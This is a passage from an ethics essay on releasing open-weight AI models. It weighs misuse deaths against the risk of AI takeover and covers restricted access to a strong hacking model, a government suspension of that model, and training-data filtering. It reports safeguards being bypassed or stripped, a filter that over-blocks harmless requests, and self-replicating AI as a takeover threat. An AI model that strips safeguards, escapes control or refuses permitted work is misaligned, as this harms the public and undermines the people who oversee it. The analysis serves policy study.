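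The problem is worse if all five laboratories finish in the same week, because each can say that the other four will publish anyway, so its own release adds nothing. If all five then publish and the victims lose $3 billion, this reasoning implies that nobody caused any of the loss. This differs from the unilateralist's curse because it can happen even if no laboratory misjudges the danger.

Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither made a difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. A laboratory therefore can't excuse a release just by predicting that its rivals will do the same.

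The laboratory's own actions may also help make the prediction come true. Moonshot published training tools along with K3, which could help the next developer catch up sooner, and a company that loses customers to a free model may publish one itself. If earlier laboratories had held back, the predicted six months might have been twelve.

Still, if its rivals really will publish, a laboratory that withholds its model protects people only for a while, and some of those people are worse off as a result. Its best course is probably to offer to hold back if the others do, and to support rules that bind them all, such as Amodei's global testing. Even a temporary delay can do a lot of good if software makers use the time to fix their software.

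People who make this argument tend to forget that it also applies to benefits. If an equal model is six months away, a release provides only six months of extra benefit. Suppose a release produces 150 million dollars of benefit and 100 million of harm each month. The net gain is 300 million dollars over six months and 1.5 billion over 30. If the benefits are worth only 50 million a month, release is a mistake over either period. A short gap makes the decision less important but does not turn a harmful release into a good one. A laboratory that plays down its model's danger because others will soon publish a similar one also cannot easily claim that the public urgently needs its weights.

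### Keeping open models behind the frontier

Developers could limit the danger by publishing only models well behind the best closed ones. In his AI Frontiers article of August 2025, Brooks wrote that OpenAI and Meta had already converged on this policy without saying so. He objected that everyone else would have to rent the best AI from a few companies, and called the result "digital feudalism". A bank or a hospital would have no equally capable model to inspect, adapt and run privately.

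Brooks thinks governments should restrict a model only if its risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome remedy exists. He wants them to consider how bad the danger would be and how confident they are in that estimate. Others can also reduce the risk, such as companies that sell DNA and banks that block suspicious payments. Brooks is much closer to Amodei than their reputations suggest, since he would accept a rule that frontier developers get outside evaluations before release and explain their decisions. They differ mainly over what to do when an evaluation is inconclusive, in which case Brooks would generally allow the release.

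That is a good default for harms that people can repair. In 2025 he could also write that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. After GLM-5.3 that is hard to maintain for hacking, so by his own standard the case for some precautions is now stronger. When a mistake might be catastrophic and permanent, confident evidence may come only after the catastrophe.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), oppose any prior commitment to openness. A company that promises today to publish all its future models is committing to release systems whose abilities nobody yet knows. This is a strong objection to a strict duty to release. It does not rule out a pro tanto duty, under which the company would start from a presumption in favor of sharing but decide about each model once it knew what the model could do.

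If companies stop giving their best models away, as Meta did for a time, governments may have to fund open models at the frontier. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, thinks it would be a bad outcome for the state to provide AI as a public good. A government that supplied everyone's AI could decide what that AI would discuss, and people who distrusted the government would still have to rely on it.

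Supporters of public AI can reply that Tan and colleagues want public institutions to run models alongside private companies, not replace them, just as a public library does not stop anyone from buying books. The industry letter suggests instead that the government pay for computing and shared data while companies and universities build the models. Open weights also limit the danger Ball fears, because a citizen could download a state-funded model and retrain it. His objection is serious if the state becomes the only supplier, but it has little force against Amodei's use of "public good", which concerns what an open model costs its users, not who made it.

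### A framework from a company that publishes its weights

In November, Z.AI and Concordia AI published the risk framework for open-weight models by Tse and colleagues. It covers only models near the frontier in dangerous fields, so that smaller projects are exempt. For the models it covers, it is stricter than one might expect from a company that relies on open release. Tse and colleagues say developers of open models should set more cautious limits than developers of closed models, because the latter can still catch misuse after release.

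Suppose a closed service stops 90 per cent of attempted crimes, while the safeguards on an open model with the same abilities stop only 20 per cent because most criminals remove them. Then 10 per cent of attempts succeed with the closed model and 80 per cent with the open one, eight times as many. A society that would tolerate no more than 100 crimes a year could accept a closed model that attracted 1,000 attempts, but an open one only if it attracted 125 or fewer. Amodei's proposal to test open and closed models alike is compatible with setting different limits for them.

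Tse and colleagues would estimate the danger from where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the harm. Because society's defenses can improve, a model that is unsafe to publish now could become safe later. A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous once hospitals install fixes quickly, and a model that knows about viruses is less dangerous once DNA sellers check their orders.

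Tse and colleagues also think that the largest open models are mainly at risk of misuse by well-resourced attackers, since running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing. That makes a lone teenager somewhat less worrying. But an attacker can rent the computers, and someone else can remove the safeguards and share the altered copy, as Tse and colleagues warn. If Vonk's figure of 1,200 dollars is right, a small gang could afford to remove the safeguards from GLM-5.3.

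Z.AI published GLM-5.3 before the framework came out, and Fasano and colleagues could usually get past the model's safeguards. Z.AI has now endorsed the principle that open models need a wider margin of safety, and its customers and critics can hold its next model to that principle. The framework is voluntary, however, and a company that delayed a release because of it might lose customers to one that did not.

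### Deaths from misuse against the risk of AI takeover

Some people expect open models to cause many deaths but still think that releasing them may be for the best. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued this in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), a forum post about models that could substantially help amateurs make biological weapons.

Greenblatt guesses that releasing such models openly would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with a world where only closed models with good safeguards had these abilities. Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a terrible pandemic. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and he thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of something similar by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so his total implies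 either an increase nearer 0.3 points or some pandemics worse than COVID-19. He calls the estimate very uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many competent people want to start an epidemic.

If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights exceed those of closed models by that much. Based only on these deaths and benefits, he would consider such releases harmful.

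The deciding factor for him is the danger that much more powerful AI will escape human control. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study how models work and practise making them safe, and they show the public what AI can do. If three years of open release caused 300,000 deaths but reduced the larger danger by one part in 5,000, that reduction would save 320,000 lives.

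The larger number is so large that a tiny change in it decides the result, and nobody can measure a change that small. Greenblatt grants that open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable, which could bring the danger sooner. If release increased the risk of takeover by one part in 5,000 instead, it would cause 620,000 deaths in all. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk. The evidence that release reduces it is not much stronger. Someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely, or expects governments to handle the danger well, has little reason to accept the certain increase in pandemic risk.

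Safer AI would also protect the people who might die in a pandemic, so the risk and the benefit fall on roughly the same population, unlike in the case of Stable Diffusion's deepfakes of women. This partly answers Hansson's worry about fairness. But nobody asked the people at risk, and Greenblatt does not think a company may decide for them. He calls such a release "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a representative citizens' assembly, has approved it. He would not campaign for these releases, and he advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against them either.

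But he thinks open release would probably do more harm than good once models could speed up AI research by about half, or copy themselves and survive without human help. He thinks the same is probably true once they could greatly speed up the design of new biological weapons. Before that point, he wants developers to remove dangerous virology from the training data, which he guesses might cut the risk by half or two-thirds. Moonshot later took a similar precaution against hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro. He also admits that open weights would matter much less if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models.

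## Claude Mythos Preview and Kimi K3.1 Pro: sharing with limits

A developer that is afraid to publish a model can still share it with selected recipients, or leave dangerous material out of the training data and then publish the weights. These two policies exclude different people and fail in different ways. In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was very good at hacking, to about 200 organisations, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing some of its hacking ability.

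### Who received Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the model could also write working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic withheld it from the public and started Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million worth of free use.

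Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The Hacker News (2026) counts 6,202 such flaws in more than 1,000 open source projects.

In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose them because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

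This is a sensible way to begin, because people can benefit from Mythos Preview without using it. If Apple uses it to fix a flaw, everyone who installs the fix is safer. Similarly, health services vaccinate nurses early because nurses who don't catch a disease can't pass it to their patients.

Still, most of the organisations that need such a model did not get it. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing has reached one in a thousand. Microsoft's repairs to Windows don't fix flaws in a booking system that a hospital wrote itself.

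### Deciding who is protected first

Suppose Anthropic can take on only one new partner this month. One candidate maintains an office program with 100 million users, and an attack on it would cost each user 10 dollars. The other maintains software for ventilators in 500 clinics, and an attack on it would kill 20 patients. Even if each life is valued at 10 million dollars, the deaths total 200 million dollars, while the users' losses total a billion. Someone who adds up losses would therefore choose the office program, but Scanlon would choose the ventilators, because no user's objection to losing 10 dollars is nearly as strong as a patient's objection to dying.

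Counting the people an attack would affect also favours large countries. Malawi has only about 20 million people, so an attack on every clinic there could not affect 100 million. Anthropic's figure of 100 million describes most of its partners and is not a minimum, so a Malawian ministry could still qualify. But a company that starts with the most widely used software will tend to reach such a ministry late.

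Anthropic also has its own interests. Amazon and Google, two of the launch partners, are major investors in the company. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, also launch partners, sell security services and gained a tool that many of their rivals lacked. Anyone choosing which organisations to help first would probably include all four, but rivals have only Anthropic's word that it chose them for the right reasons.

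Norman Daniels and James Sabin studied how health insurers ration treatment. They suggest that when reasonable people disagree about priorities, an insurer should publish its reasons, rely on reasons that patients could accept as relevant, and let patients appeal, and that someone should make sure it does all this. By that standard, Anthropic was right to publish its general grounds, but it would do better to let a clinic it turned down appeal to an independent panel.

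Fairness also concerns the people who make the repairs. Anthropic says the main difficulty is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. The Hacker News's figures come to about six serious flaws per open source project, and volunteers maintain many of these projects. If each repair takes a volunteer two weekends, six will take her three months. Sending her the list without help leaves her with all of that work and her users with little protection until it is done. Many Glasswing partners now use the model to write repairs, and Anthropic is discussing with others how to do much more of this for open source software.

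Joshua Saxe, the former tester of Meta's models, thinks this kind of caution backfires because limiting access to a few partners mostly keeps hacking tools from defenders. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that companies should make their best hacking tools widely available in closed models and watch for abuse. He says defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before they release it. Skilled attackers, he adds, avoid monitored services and can use an open-weight model a few months later anyway.

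His argument is weaker in the first few weeks after a new model finds flaws in every browser, when nobody has repaired them, but it gets stronger over time. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse, so a clinic that waits that long for access gets no head start.

### The American government and Fable 5

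On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including filters that blocked many hacking-related requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reports that OpenAI later did something similar, planning a broad release of Astra but keeping the model's full hacking power for a limited group of testers.

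Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's foreign employees too. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers that Fable 5's safeguards had failed to block some requests to find software flaws. Anthropic answered that other companies' public models could find the same flaws, so Fable 5 added no danger. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, points out that the July letter on open weights, which Anthropic did not sign, made much the same argument. But unlike the publisher of an open model, Anthropic could still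 change every user's version. It added a filter to block what the researchers had done, although the filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to the department's letter, quoted in Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that these were American organisations. Foreign partners had to wait longer, although Anthropic had chosen them because an attack on them could be catastrophic. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and both models returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes the rules as ad hoc and notes that OpenAI had just limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request.

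So a company that limits access does not decide alone who gets its model. A German engineer who had come to rely on Fable 5 in those three days lost access because of an order from a government she cannot vote for. This is domination in Pettit's sense, even if the officials acted wisely. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a legal process that is fair, transparent and based on technical facts. Such a process would protect American customers better than the order did, but it would help the engineer less because American law may treat foreigners differently.

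But the power to shut a model off is also the reason to limit access to it. If Fable 5 had been helping criminals break into hospitals, shutting it off would have protected patients in Germany too. The engineer has a good complaint about how the government used this power, but a weaker case that the power shouldn't exist.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 23 October, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training. Moonshot noticed that this training was making the model steadily better at hacking. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

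Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real programs. For each flaw, a model had to build a working attack within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
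| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the unfiltered version had scored 57 points higher than Kimi K3, and the removal reduced that lead by fewer than 10 points. If the scores carried over to real attacks, a criminal who tried to exploit 1,000 known flaws would succeed with 810 using the filtered version, 905 using the unfiltered version, and 333 using Kimi K3, which was published three months earlier.

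The company wanted only to ensure that an open release did not extend what AI can do in hacking. It said K3.1 Pro was still behind both DeepSeek's model and closed models that had been public for at least three months. However, this rule has the same weakness as the comparison OpenAI used for gpt-oss, because the limit rises whenever somebody publishes a better model.

Britain's AISI has since tested K3.1 Pro on simulated computer networks, where a model must carry out an attack with many steps. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new networks, though neither completed the hardest. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to selected partners in June, and by November anyone could download a model comparable on these tests, even after Moonshot's removal.

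The removal was still worth doing, since ordinary users seem to have lost little by it. On a test of AI programming agents, the released model scored 65.7 per cent, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. A comparison with the unfiltered version would be better evidence. Moonshot also deserves credit for publishing both hacking scores, which show how little the removal achieved. Maier suggests that other developers could report the same comparison.

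### Filtering out dangerous biology

Hacking skills may be unusually hard to remove from a model because they overlap so much with programming. Repairing a faulty program requires a good deal of knowledge about how programs fail, which is also useful for hacking. Dangerous biology depends more on specialised facts, which a developer can leave out of the training data without making the model worse at history or arithmetic.

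Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Some learned from ordinary data, and others from data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The filter first searched for suspicious terms, then used a second program to judge the documents that contained them. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

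The filtered models contained much less knowledge of dangerous biology and did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The gap lasted when the researchers trained the models further on as much as 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can train them further.

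Filtering has two important limits. A filtered model lacks certain facts but can still reason, so it may be able to use a dangerous document that someone gives it. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a model that large might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of its training data. Thinking Machines Lab, which would like to use this method, calls it "an active research question rather than an established solution".

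The Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2 in 2025. They trained it on DNA instead of text, using about 9 trillion letters of genetic code from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals, plants and fungi, but kept those that infect bacteria. Evo 2 therefore performs poorly on human viruses, but it can still help predict which changes in the breast cancer gene BRCA1 are harmful.

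Evo 2's developers published its weights, code and training data, so outsiders can check what was left out of the data. In this respect, a filtered model can be more open than an ordinary open-weight one. But James Black and colleagues found in 2025 that people could restore part of the missing ability, so excluding data makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out.

Filtering can also harm people. A scientist who develops vaccines against human viruses gets little help from Evo 2, so her patients may wait longer. A developer could combine both kinds of limit by publishing the filtered model and giving vetted laboratories access to a complete one. The scientist would then have to apply for access, but a student with a question about breast cancer would not.

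### Other ways to achieve the goals of openness

The case for such substitutes is older than either model. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers could pursue the goals of open source in less risky ways. They considered three goals: letting outsiders evaluate AI, speeding up useful progress, and spreading control. They proposed special access for researchers and auditors, secure collaborations, and a larger public role in developing and governing AI. They also admitted that these methods have shortcomings. The table adds what a defender of open weights might say is missing:

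| Goal | Substitute | What people still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders evaluate the model | Access for researchers and auditors | Independence from the developer |
| More people improve and adapt AI | Secure collaborations, or fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Privacy, and the right to make changes the developer dislikes |
| Control does not rest with a few companies | A public say in decisions about AI | A copy nobody can take away |

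A researcher who finds an embarrassing fault in a closed model may worry that the company will not renew her access. If she had the weights, she could publish her finding and keep working. An independent body could reduce this problem by deciding which researchers get access.

Privacy is harder to replace. To detect misuse of Fable 5, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, and conceded that this had real drawbacks with them. A hospital might accept such a rule if it trusted the company, but Gladstein's dissident could not. Monitoring helps protect strangers from misuse because it lets the company see what users are doing.

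Limited access also restricts what users may change. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers might let a school in Phnom Penh improve a model's Khmer but forbid it to remove a safety filter that keeps blocking biology lessons. With the weights, the school could do both, but a terrorist with the weights could also remove the filter, which is why the company forbids it.

A contract could stop a company from withdrawing a service for commercial reasons, but it could not have overruled the government's order on Fable 5. Putting copies with trusted institutions in several countries would do more to make access permanent, although each new copy would increase the risk of theft.

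Better institutions can therefore narrow these gaps but can't close them all. Anyone who can refuse a criminal can also refuse an honest user, by mistake or out of malice. A court or an independent panel may use that power more fairly than a company would, but it still has the power. Someone who thinks nobody should have it will be satisfied only if the weights are released, and must then accept that nobody can stop a criminal from using the model.

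### Releasing models in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers release models in tiers of access instead of choosing between open and closed. A careful risk assessment would determine each model's tier, and a developer would publish the weights only when there was credible evidence that people could manage the risks. The rules would be stricter for advanced models than for small ones. Some of the ten most downloaded text models of 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, so a single rule would make little sense.

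Tiers work only if companies share common standards. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. If Anthropic puts a model in the most restricted tier and a competitor publishes a similar one five months later, the restriction has only delayed public access to such a model by five months.

The proposal also puts the burden of proof on the developer who wants to publish. If tests of a new model are inconclusive, Özcan and colleagues would keep it restricted, while Brooks would generally allow its release. Thinking Machines Lab takes a position between these, widening access in stages as the evidence allows, from a monitored service to fine-tuning on its own servers to open weights.

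A pro tanto duty to release is compatible with any of these positions, because it leaves open how much evidence a developer needs before withholding a model. It seems best to let the amount depend on how severe the harm could be. A developer should publish a model whose worst likely outcome is more spam unless there is evidence of danger, but it should have evidence of safety before publishing one whose worst likely outcome is an epidemic.

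### Which duties limited sharing can fulfil

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument requires only that the benefits of AI be spread, and limited sharing can fulfil that duty. Glasswing spreads them to people whose software gets repaired, including many who have never heard of Mythos, but not yet to the hospital with its own booking system. Limited sharing can also fulfil a duty of rescue, because a patient threatened by an attack on her ventilator needs someone to repair the software and has no use for the model's weights.

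The argument that the public helped create AI with its writing supports a secure right to use AI. Mythos Preview does not provide that right, since most people cannot use it. Fable 5 comes closer, but access to it is not very secure, especially for foreigners, because a government can suspend it within hours.

Selective access does not address the concerns of people who think users should control the programs they run, or who fear that a few companies will dominate everyone else. It may even make domination worse, because the company and the government together decide whose software is safe. Releasing filtered weights addresses both concerns much better. People can keep Kimi K3.1 Pro, change it and run it in private, and Stallman's principles allow Moonshot to leave out abilities it does not want to provide. But users still lack the training data, which Stallman thinks they need.

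Neither policy would satisfy a strict duty to publish everything. That duty would require Moonshot to release the version that solved 90.5 per cent of the hacking tasks, and Evo 2's developers to train the model on human viruses or help others do so. These demands are hard to defend because the extra benefit would go to a few specialists, whom the developers could help in safer ways.

Either policy can satisfy a pro tanto duty, as long as the limits last no longer than the reasons for them. In April, Anthropic could argue that wider access to Mythos Preview would help criminals find unpatched flaws. That reason is weaker now that criminals can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Refusing a clinic's security team access to Mythos Preview today would protect hardly anyone.
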